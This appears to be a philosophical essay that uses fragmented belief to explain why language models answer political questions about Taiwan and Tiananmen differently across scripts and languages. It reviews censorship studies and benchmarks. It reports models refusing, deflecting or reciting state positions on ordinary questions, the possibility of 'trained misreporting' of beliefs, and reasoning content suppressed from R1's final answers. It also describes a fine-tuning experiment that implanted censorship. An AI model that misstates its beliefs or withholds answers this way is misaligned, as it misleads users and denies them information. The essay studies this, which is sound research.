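# Fragmented belief as an explanation of inconsistent political answers from language models

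## What it would be for a model to believe two contrary things

Language models sometimes give contrary answers to the same political question when a user asks it in another language or script. One explanation, from the philosophy of mind, is that their beliefs are fragmented. A believer's beliefs may be divided into parts, called fragments, that are each consistent but guide behaviour in different situations and may contradict one another. For example, a woman might write "third floor" whenever a form asks where her friend works, yet walk to the fourth floor whenever she visits.

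NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is a clear case among language models. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked it in Chinese whether Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China (PRC), once in Simplified characters, which are used in the PRC, Singapore and Malaysia, and once in Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.97 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such split, so Bolt is not simply worse at reading one of the scripts. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and holds that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is not part of the PRC. The gap does not depend on that view, since it compares the model with itself, but it comes from one heavily compressed version of one model.

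A state position is an answer to a political question that a government requires or promotes, such as the answer that Taiwan belongs to the PRC. (Chinese rules of 2023 forbid public AI services to generate content that would "incite the splitting of the country".) A contrary answer is an answer from the same model that conflicts with the state position. In many reported cases, the two answers conflict less directly than in Bolt's. In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Taiwan's sovereignty for the broadcaster DW. The Chinese answer called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, while the English one described a place that runs itself as an independent state but lacks wide legal recognition. A person could accept most of both answers. Still, some kind of divergence is common. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026)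 reports that 15 of 17 models varied in their answers on Taiwan between Chinese and English, although the scores it prints differ for only 12. *Model Audit*, a comparison of commercial models, found that every one tended to be more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese.

### Weights, context and instance

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts well how a text continues. Bolt has 74 billion weights. Once training ends, they stay the same in every conversation. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Ko's figures of 0.97 and 0.06 are the shares of this probability that fell on words for "yes" rather than words for "no".

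The context is the text a model receives at a given step, including the user's question and everything earlier in the conversation. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a service places at the start of the context, usually hidden from the user. Ko put four sentences in the system prompt of an edited build of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stating among other things that Taiwan has not been under PRC jurisdiction since 1949. On a scale from −1 (always the PRC's position) to +1 (always Taiwan's), the model's answers in Simplified Chinese moved from −0.15 to +0.95. Ko cautions that such a test measures how readily a model follows its context, not what it knows.

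Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

An instance is the model running in one conversation, with that conversation's text as its context. If a thousand people talk to one model at the same time, there are a thousand instances but only one set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use the term "virtual instance" because the computation for a single conversation may run on machines in several cities. Bolt's "yes" and "no" therefore came from the same weights applied to two different contexts. Whether a belief would belong to the weights, the instance or something in between is a separate, hard problem.

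### True statements, honest speakers

People who come across contrary answers are quick to call one of them a lie, which is a claim about what the speaker believes. Several related words imply different things.

A statement is truthful if it is true, whatever the speaker believes. A pupil who correctly guesses that Australia's capital is Canberra has made a truthful statement. A speaker is honest if she states what she believes and does not try to mislead. A museum guide who has read last season's sign and tells visitors that the doors close at six, when they now close at five, is honest even though her answer is false. A statement is sincere if it expresses what the speaker believes, as when a dinner guest who likes the soup says so.

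Sincerity and honesty can come apart. An estate agent who remarks that the roof is new, which he believes, in order to keep a buyer from asking about the damp cellar has made a sincere statement and is not being honest. He lies only when he says something he believes to be false in order to mislead, for instance that the cellar is dry. (Suppose the cellar dried out last week without his knowing. On this definition he has still lied, though some philosophers also require a lie to be false.)

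If the question means the same in both scripts, Bolt's two answers cannot both be true, but a false answer can still be honest. A model that believed Taiwan belonged to the PRC would be honest in saying so, even if it was wrong, and a model with no belief on the subject could not lie about it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators who measure deception already assume that the model has beliefs, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes. Honesty is harder to judge in a speaker with two contrary beliefs, because accounts of sincerity disagree about which of the two a statement has to express.

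### What it takes to have a belief

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains how to infer these states from behaviour alone. The system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. For example, a man who wants to stay dry and picks up an umbrella on his way out believes that rain is coming, because the umbrella helps only if it is.

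Bolt is a hard case for this procedure. The single belief that Taiwan belongs to the PRC predicts its answer in Simplified characters but not in Traditional characters, and the opposite belief predicts only the Traditional answer. An interpretationist can instead attribute one belief for each script. This does more than restate the two answers, because it also predicts others. Anyone who believes that Taiwan belongs to the PRC should also think it is under PRC jurisdiction, and Ko found that the probability of a "yes" to that question was 0.67 in Simplified characters and 0.03 in Traditional.

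But behaviour becomes easier to fit with each fragment added, and an interpretation that gives the model a separate belief for each possible wording of a question can fit any behaviour. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for sets of beliefs and desires that are coherent and fairly simple, and for interpretations that do not divide the system too finely. So for an interpretationist, the case for fragmented belief depends on how much behaviour a small number of fragments can predict.

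Representationalists accept that prediction matters, but they also require an internal state with the right content that plays the role of a belief. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a user who mentions a personal detail early in a conversation, which the model refers to later. An interpretationist may already say that something in the model formed a belief and used it. A representationalist may agree, but will also look for a representation of that detail that the model uses in its processing. In Bolt's case, representationalists would look for a state that represents Taiwan as belonging to the PRC and contributes to the answer. They would expect it to affect other outputs too, such as how the model drafts a travel itinerary or summarises a treaty.

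A state can have the right content without being a belief, just as an encyclopedia carries information but believes nothing. This is a problem for the easiest argument that models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) begins with that argument, which is that models can say what the capital of France is, so it is natural to take them to know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Even minds that have beliefs also represent things they don't believe, as a novelist does when describing a murder. On that paper's view, beliefs differ from other representations in their standards of correctness, since a false belief is a mistake but someone can suppose something false without making one. A model could represent the claims of Beijing and of Taipei equally well and believe neither. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state would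 have to meet to count as belief-like, because researchers were already reading "beliefs" off models' internal activity without an agreed account of what they were looking for.

### The case for doubt

Some sceptics doubt that language models have the kind of internal states that could count as contrary beliefs. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) frames the dispute as one about the algorithm behind a model's behaviour. Either representations like those in biological cognition drive the behaviour at least in part, or it comes entirely from memorisation and stochastic table look-up. If it is all look-up, a question in Simplified characters leads to one entry and the same question in Traditional characters leads to another, and the two entries can differ without being contrary beliefs.

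One of Ko's results is consistent with this. Bolt gave a probability of 1.00 that Taiwan is part of the PRC when the question was in Simplified characters. When the subject was changed to "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the form that Taiwan's government uses, the probability dropped to 0.33. Ko suggests two explanations. PRC texts constantly repeat the sentence about Taiwan but have little reason to use it with "the Republic of China", so the new wording may not match a formula that Bolt learned. Or the name may signal a Taiwanese source, much as Traditional characters do.

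Other doubts about whether models have beliefs concern coherence. Smolin and Wilder collect findings that models act in contradictory ways when a problem is framed differently, that their actions do not match their stated beliefs, and that their probabilities break the rules of probability. They add that people do all of this too. So incoherence alone cannot show that models lack beliefs, unless it also shows that people lack them.

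*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change a belief in the face of strong counter-evidence. A model's weights do not change after training, so it seems to follow that the model has no beliefs. The reply distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep or thinking of something else, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. The argument could rule out dispositional beliefs and still leave the model with occurrent beliefs that come and go within a conversation. I find this reply fair as far as it goes, but defenders of fragmented belief still have to explain how a model could have fragments, because a fragment is supposed to persist while it is not in use.

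### Five explanations of contrary answers

Contrary answers like Bolt's have at least five possible explanations.

- Fragmented belief: the model has contrary beliefs in separate fragments, and some feature of the question, such as its script, brings one fragment or the other into use.
- Trained misreporting: the model has one belief, and training has taught it to state something else in some situations.
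- No stable belief: the model has no settled belief on the matter, and each answer follows whatever text usually goes with a question in that wording.
- Different personas: the question leads the model to adopt one character or another, each with stable dispositions, and the contrary views belong to the characters.
- A different question: the words mean different things in the two settings, so that the answers do not really conflict.

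DeepSeek's model R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning can support more than one explanation of its answers. Ko found in it the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". A spokesman can convey a position without believing it, so this line fits trained misreporting. But R1's reasoning also stated flatly that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, as a believer would.

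The persona explanation draws on a common account of how developers make chatbots. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, late training and system prompts shape the character of a helpful AI assistant, and by default the model predicts what that character would do. A question in Simplified Chinese might call up a somewhat different character than a question in English.

The word "China" gives a concrete basis for the idea that the question itself changes. In the constitutional terms of the Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, "China" can mean that republic. A Taiwanese reader who takes it that way could agree that Taiwan is part of China without accepting Beijing's claim. Ko reports that, in Traditional characters, Bolt gave a probability of 0.48 to the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory, and 0.03 to a version that names both states in full.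 The question of whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC doesn't have that ambiguity, so a difference in meaning would have to come from another word, perhaps "belong", which can refer to a legal claim or to actual control.

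## What Chinese models say about Taiwan and Tiananmen when the question changes

Bolt comes from an American company, but people who complain that AI repeats state positions usually have Chinese models in mind. Developers in China work under rules that restrict what their services may say about Taiwan. Some Chinese models change their answer when the question changes, as Bolt does. Others give the state position in nearly every version of the question, so there is little inconsistency for fragmented belief to explain.

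### What the rules ask of an answer

The Chinese government issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. According to the English translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they exempt developers who do not offer such services to the public there.

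Article 4 of China's generative AI rules requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bars them from inciting subversion of state power. Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed 2026 comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, also quotes bans on "harming the nation's image" and "inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability". Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration. Companies must also screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

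These clauses forbid certain content but don't prescribe what a chatbot must say about Taiwan, so a company can avoid the forbidden content by having its chatbot say nothing. The regulator may want more than that. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which says official auditors concentrated on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. It is unclear from this phrase whether a polite refusal counts as appropriate.

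### Filters, refusals and written answers

A company can control an answer in several places, and only one of them has any bearing on belief.

A server filter is a program, separate from the model, that runs on the company's machines and blocks some questions or answers. When Ko asked Alibaba's Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country and when its National Day is, the service returned an error code. The model may never have received the questions. Chinese regulators have pressed companies to improve such filters. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 official report that praises several firms for blocking sensitive content more accurately.

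In a refusal, the model itself writes a reply that declines to answer. Pan and Xu give an example from the Chinese model ChatGLM, which apologised and said that as an AI assistant it could only provide objective information. Because a refusal comes from the model's weights, it can persist when someone downloads the model and runs it on their own computer, without the company's filter.

When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, DeepSeek's R1 wrote that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China's territory since ancient times.

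Only a written answer can express a belief about Taiwan. The error code comes from a different program, and the refusal comes from the model but is compatible with any view on the subject. Even a written answer may recite a position without expressing a belief.

Some replies, which can be called deflections, fall between refusals and answers. In Ko's October tests, Bolt was asked "Do you support Taiwan independence?" three times in each Chinese script. In four of the six replies it wrote only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers, always in Simplified characters. It never did so in English. Deflection is much more common in Chinese than in English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a test of four Chinese models in which 23% of the political answers in Chinese steered the user to official channels, hedged heavily or otherwise avoided helping, compared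 with 2% of those in English. Counting only outright refusals would miss most of that difference.

Chinese models may also be refusing less and answering more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes this shift in models that handle images as well as text. If it extends to other Chinese models, newer ones will make more statements that could express a belief, but also more that are rehearsed.

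### Ten questions about Taiwan in two languages

Ko's February benchmark asks ten questions about Taiwan. The first asks the model to introduce Taiwan as a country. The other nine cover whether Taiwan is a country, its political status, who governs it, which country it belongs to, its president, its National Day, its capital, its relationship with China, and the independence movement. Ko wrote the questions in Traditional Chinese and made English versions, which two bilingual researchers checked by translating them back. He then sent them to 17 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

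To pass, an answer must not evade the question, must acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and must avoid a list of phrases that Ko associates with Beijing, such as "inalienable part" of China and "province of China". A human reviews expressions such as "one country, two systems". The table gives the scores of all six Chinese models and of five others for comparison.

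| Model | Country of developer | Passes in Traditional Chinese | Passes in English | Questions with the same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 | 9 |
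| Claude Opus 4.5 | USA | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | USA | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | USA | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | USA | 10 | 10 | 10 |

DeepSeek Chat has the largest gap between languages, and it did worse in English. A model that had simply absorbed Chinese state media should be closer to Beijing in Chinese. Ko suggests that its developers may have tuned it to carry Beijing's message to foreign readers, though he calls the idea speculative. Chinese models do not share a pattern, since MiniMax M2 did slightly better in English, and R1 and Qwen3 Max failed everything in both languages.

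Ten questions is also a very small sample. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046 for DeepSeek Chat, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but he uses an approximation meant for larger samples. Four of the model's ten verdicts changed between languages, all in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125. Kimi K2.5, Qwen 2.5 and MiniMax M2 each changed on three questions, in mixed directions, which could easily be noise.

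Ko's Chinese questions were all in Traditional characters, and he lists the missing Simplified version as a significant limitation. DW's test of DeepSeek, described in the last section, found the opposite pattern, with the state position in Chinese and a looser description in English. The two tests used different questions and took place about a year apart. If DW's questions were in Simplified characters, script could also be part of the reason, since Traditional characters may lead the model to draw on text of Taiwanese origin.

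The scoring treats Taiwan's sovereignty as fact, so an answer that only called Taiwan's status contested would fail. Someone who accepts Beijing's claim could reverse the scores and call R1 the most accurate model in the table. In October, Ko criticised this kind of scoring, including his own version. When he applied the rules to new answers, the models closest to Taiwan's position failed mostly because they attributed Beijing's claim to Beijing or denied it. For example, "Beijing calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China" contains the same banned phrase as the bare claim.

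A failed question is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Some of Qwen3 Max's zeros came from server errors, and others from answers claiming that Taiwan is a provincial-level region of the PRC. The American models failed in Chinese partly because some answers opened with the PRC's perspective, which can be a fair way to report a dispute. Comparing the verdicts on a model's answers in the two languages is more useful for studying fragmentation, since the same standard applies to both, though a verdict may change even when the model's claim does not.

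### DeepSeek R1 in two larger studies

The largest collection of R1's political answers comes from Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*. They drew up 96 sensitive topics using an archive, compiled by the news organisation China Digital Times, of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They then gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more. To remove questions that any model might decline for safety reasons, they dropped those that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. They kept only the questions to which R1 gave either a refusal or a standard reply favourable to China, without any of the reasoning it normally writes first. This left about 10,030 English questions.

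In this set, 97.3% of R1's replies were standard favourable answers and 2.7% were refusals. R1's political behaviour thus consists overwhelmingly of statements, which, unlike refusals, could express a belief. The set includes only questions that R1 censored, so these percentages do not show how often it censors. To measure that, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each topic. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the 96 topics. Its lowest rate, about 67%, was on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming.

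Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, and in each of these languages nearly all the censored replies were standard favourable answers. So R1 says much the same thing in Chinese as in English. Some of the drop in Farsi could arise because the researchers picked questions that R1 had already censored once, and a second test of any such set tends to give a lower rate. The Chinese figure suggests that this effect is small. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the developers paid more attention to some languages than to others in training. However, they counted the remaining Farsi replies only as uncensored, and an uncensored reply might describe the dispute neutrally without contradicting the state position.

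DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, behaved quite differently from R1. It gave standard favourable answers to 12.9% of the same questions and refused 0.5%, mostly ones about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and these censored at most 0.3% of the questions. At least on politics, then, one model's answers are a poor guide to what a related model will say.

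Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 general reasoning examples mixed with some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these in the training data, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics scores held up. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics. It seems unlikely that 30 examples replaced everything the model had learned about Taiwan in its original training. They may have taught it what to say without changing what it had learned, which would fit the trained misreporting account. They may also have made one body of information easier to call up than another, which is closer to the fragmentation account. The experiment measured only the answers, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

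A second study of R1 seems at first to contradict the first one. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from the same archive and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China, using DeepSeek's own service between February and March 2025. The service blocked four topics with an error message and returned a blank reply to eight more. For another 72 topics, about 11%, R1's visible reasoning contained some of the topic's keywords but its final answer contained none. Suppression was most common for topics in law, politics and history. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics was suppressed.

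Qiu and colleagues found suppression on about one topic in eight, while Naseh and colleagues found it almost everywhere. The gap is probably due to how they defined it. Qiu and colleagues looked for missing keywords, so their test would not flag an answer that declares Taiwan an inalienable part of China, because the answer contains the word "Taiwan". Naseh and colleagues counted such answers as censorship. The questions were also worded differently, and an invitation to comment on a social issue leaves a model more room than a pointed question from Reddit. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier study had tested smaller models derived from R1, but its high rates came from R1 itself, and the smaller models hardly censored anything.

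### What models say about Tiananmen

Chinese models usually have a position to state on Taiwan, but the Chinese state largely prefers silence about the killings in Beijing in June 1989, and the models' answers reflect this difference.

Ko tested this in October with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a downloadable model from Alibaba. He asked it openly about 1989 nine times each in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. It refused in 23 of the 27 cases, including all nine in English. In the other four, it gave the official narrative and declined to go into detail. None of the 27 replies stated that the army had fired on civilians. The model answered much more readily about Taiwan. Of its 243 open answers, most of which concerned Taiwan, 166 contained the phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant, nearly always at the beginning.

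When Ko asked only for a yes or no, Qwen did answer about 1989, but its answers were nearly uninformative. In Traditional Chinese, it gave a probability of 0.57 to the statement that the army fired on civilians and 0.58 to the denial. These numbers don't contradict the state position, and they could reflect ignorance, training to avoid the subject, or no belief either way.

Bolt treated the topic more ordinarily, refusing once in 243 open answers. When it used Beijing's terms for the protests, such as "counter-revolutionary riot", it attributed them to the Chinese government, and when it gave the official death toll of 241, it also reported other estimates. The script of the question made much less difference than it did for Taiwan.

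Pan and Xu found a broadly similar reluctance to answer across Chinese models. They put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and most of the models date from that year, though they added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone doesn't explain it.

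Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, and DeepSeek had the highest share, at around 22%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. It would be odd to treat that answer as a hidden political conviction. Pan and Xu note that sparse training data can also lead a model to invent things, so an answer like this may come from missing data as much as from censorship.

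The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Whatever the cause, language has its largest effect in their data on whether a model answers. If a model answers in English and refuses in Chinese, it has made only one statement, and an interpreter needs two to attribute contrary beliefs to it.

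### The same claim in different words

Ko's October tests are the best evidence on wording because he changed one feature at a time. He gave each model pairs of opposed statements, such as "Taiwan is part of the PRC" and its denial, and asked for a yes or no to each. He took most of the pairs unchanged from a 2026 study by Hsiao and added the rest himself. A pair's score is the probability of "yes" to the statement on Taiwan's side minus the probability of "yes" to the one on Beijing's side. As in the last section, scores run from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's. The table shows the averages for the original releases of Bolt and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

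| Model and topic | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, sovereignty (16 pairs) | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Qwen, sovereignty (16 pairs) | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Bolt, 1989 (3 pairs) | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
| Qwen, 1989 (3 pairs) | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

Both models' answers on sovereignty changed with the script of the question. Qwen started near the middle and moved toward Beijing's position, while Bolt started on Taiwan's side. But Qwen consistently agreed with the statement that Taiwan is part of the PRC, giving "yes" a probability of 0.92 in Traditional characters, 1.00 in Simplified and 0.90 in English. Bolt's probabilities for the same statement were 0.06, 0.91 and 0.03.

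The models' answers also depend on what the states are called. Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and "China" with the PRC's full name. Both models moved toward Taiwan's position in every script, by between 0.12 and 0.25 on average. Qwen's probability of saying yes to the PRC's claim dropped to 0.68, 0.87 and 0.29, so in English it rejected a claim it had accepted under the shorter name. Yet when Ko asked about the same claim directly in English, using the longer name, Qwen still said yes 60% of the time. He estimated Qwen's probabilities from 20 samples per prompt, and differences of this size are too large to dismiss as sampling error.

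Averages hide how the models answered each pair of statements. In Traditional characters, Qwen accepted both that Taiwan is part of the PRC (0.92) and that it is not (0.68), while Bolt rejected both statements (0.06 and 0.12). A fragment is supposed to be internally consistent, so Qwen's two answers could not both sincerely express a single fragment brought into use by Traditional characters. Bolt's answers could, read charitably, reflect the view that Taiwan's status is undetermined. For Qwen, a general tendency to agree with whatever statement it receives seems more likely.

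Bolt's score in Simplified characters poses a similar difficulty. It averages +0.05, but Bolt leans strongly on individual pairs. On the pair about PRC jurisdiction and ownership, it scored +0.75 in Traditional, +0.81 in English and −0.84 in Simplified. For the Simplified average to be near zero, Bolt must have leaned toward Taiwan on other pairs. If Simplified characters called up one coherent fragment that accepted Beijing's view, Bolt should lean toward Beijing across the whole set. A defender of fragmentation could reply that the fragments each cover less than a whole script, perhaps one for slogan-like claims and one for everyday facts about government. That would fit the scores better but require more fragments.

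### Where the differences come from

These patterns can arise without a Chinese law. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional ones. A model trained on such text would learn to associate Simplified characters with Beijing's claim about Taiwan. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study of China's media that identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. The evidence suggests that China's tight control of information affects American models too, though it does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that distinguished sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship bias in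 every model it evaluated.

The effect also appears in answers about border disputes. Ko summarises research at Johns Hopkins University in which questions in Hindi drew answers aligned with India's position and questions in Chinese drew answers aligned with China's. A model that continues the sort of text that usually surrounds a question would produce this pattern, and so would a model with a separate fragment of belief for each language.

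The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that American models also hold back on some political topics, often refusing to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping while readily criticising democratic ones. These refusals suggest that the models were trained to be cautious, more than that they hold a belief about Xi.

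### Which models change their answer

Among the models tested on Taiwan, R1 comes closest to giving the state position everywhere. It failed all ten of Ko's questions in both languages, and Naseh and colleagues found its standard answers at nearly the same rate in Chinese as in English. Qwen3 Max is similar, though server errors account for some of its failures. So is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the plain claim that Taiwan is part of the PRC, although its agreement weakens when the claim uses a longer name for Taiwan. These models may believe the state position, or may have learned to state it without believing it. Because they rarely contradict it, fragmented belief isn't needed to explain their answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, so they have no inconsistency to explain either.

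Bolt changes sides most clearly, and its developer, NVIDIA, is not subject to the Chinese rules. Its split looks more like the result of training on two bodies of text than an attempt to satisfy a regulator. NVIDIA lists data generated by Chinese models among Bolt's later training material, but Ko found no evidence that this data caused the split. DeepSeek Chat may also change sides between Chinese and English, but the evidence is only four questions. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each changed on two questions, perhaps only in how often they mentioned Beijing's view.

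One Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, may split as sharply as Bolt. Ko cites a result from the public repository of an earlier Taiwan benchmark, on which K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional characters and apparently only one in Simplified. His sentence could also mean that it passed all but one in Simplified, so the original records would need to be checked. R1 could also belong in this group if its uncensored answers in Korean and Farsi contradict what it says in Chinese.

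## David Lewis's contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street

If Bolt believes both that Taiwan belongs to the PRC and that it does not, ordinary logic would let it infer anything. From the belief that Taiwan belongs to the PRC, it follows that either Taiwan belongs to the PRC or the moon is made of cheese. Together with the belief that Taiwan does not belong to the PRC, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody with contradictory beliefs reasons like this, and an account of such beliefs has to explain why.

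Relevance logicians, who hold that premises must bear on their conclusion, reject the step that rules out the Taiwan claim and leaves the cheese claim. The American philosopher David Lewis accepted that step but proposed that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, using himself as the example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982).

### A street, a railroad and 20 degrees

Lewis, who taught at Princeton, used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three. If the first two are true, the directions of the street and the railroad differ by at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, but the third allows a difference of at most 20.

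Lewis explained the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs had split into overlapping fragments. The claim about the street belonged to one fragment, the claim about the railroad to another, and the claim that the two were parallel to both. On his account, a claim is true according to the whole system if and only if it is true according to at least one fragment.

| Claim | True according to the street fragment | True according to the railroad fragment | True according to the whole |
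|---|---|---|---|
| Nassau Street runs roughly east-west | Yes | No | Yes |
| The railroad runs roughly north-south | No | Yes | Yes |
| The two are roughly parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three of the above | No | No | No |

### Believing both claims but not their conjunction

Lewis was inclined to think that ordinary logic applies without restriction inside a fragment, though he admitted that this would take some defending. If it does, he believed not only the street claim but also its denial:

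1. The street fragment contains the claim that Nassau Street runs roughly east-west, so Lewis believed it.
2. The railroad fragment puts the tracks within 20 degrees of north-south and the street within 20 degrees of the tracks. The street is then within 40 degrees of north-south, so it does not run roughly east-west. Lewis therefore believed that too.
3. To believe the conjunction of the claim and its denial, he would have needed one fragment that contained both. Neither fragment did, so he did not believe the conjunction.

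By the same rule, Lewis believed whatever followed from any single premise he believed, because a fragment that contained the premise also implied the conclusion. He didn't always believe what followed from two premises, because each could come from a different fragment. The street fragment implies that either Nassau Street runs east-west or the moon is made of cheese, and the railroad fragment implies that Nassau Street does not run east-west. Together these imply that the moon is made of cheese, but neither fragment implies it alone. Even the inference from "A" and "B" to "A and B" can take a person from things they believe to something they don't. Lewis concluded that relevance has little to do with the matter, since that inference is as relevant as any.

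Lewis also considered a stricter rule, which counts a claim as believed only if it is true according to every fragment. Under this rule, he would have believed that the street and the railroad were parallel but had no belief about the direction of either. He accepted this as a legitimate way of speaking but noted that it leaves out things the believer has plainly affirmed. Bolt has two contrary beliefs about Taiwan under Lewis's rule and none under the stricter one. The disagreement over whether a model has fragmented beliefs or no stable belief is therefore partly about how to count beliefs. The rest is about whether each fragment guides many answers consistently or each answer depends on its own wording.

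### Two meanings and small doubts

Beliefs can also seem to conflict because of ambiguity, which Lewis discusses with the example of someone walking along a bank to get to a bank. An ambiguous sentence can be true on one reading and false on another, and a speaker may switch readings halfway through. A Taiwanese reader could accept "Taiwan is part of China and Taiwan is not part of China" by switching between two meanings of "China".

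A fragmented believer should reject the conjunction in every situation, while a speaker relying on two meanings can accept it and explain how it is true. A model's "yes" alone would not show ambiguity, because some models, apparently including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tend to agree with almost anything. The model would also have to give two meanings that fit its other answers.

Caution can also make someone believe several claims but not their conjunction. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai, 2025) starts with Anna, who believes each claim in the history book she wrote but knows that she makes mistakes. If she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims, she should be only about 37% sure that they are all true. Lai argues that her rational beliefs do not really conflict.

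Small doubts explain less inconsistency when there are few claims. At most two of Lewis's three claims can be true, so coherent probabilities for the three add up to at most 2. Someone could be 66% sure of each without any fragmentation, but not 90% sure. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so nobody can coherently be nearly sure of both. The gap between Bolt's answers in the two scripts is far too large for caution to explain.

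### Why one set of beliefs is not enough

Lewis could instead have had a single set of beliefs with a mistake in it. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues against this by describing how Lewis might have behaved. When someone asks him the way north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other.

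No single consistent set of beliefs explains all of this. If Lewis believes the street and the railroad both run north-south, he should point along Nassau Street to show north when he is standing on it. If he believes both run east-west, he should point across the tracks to show north when he is on the train.

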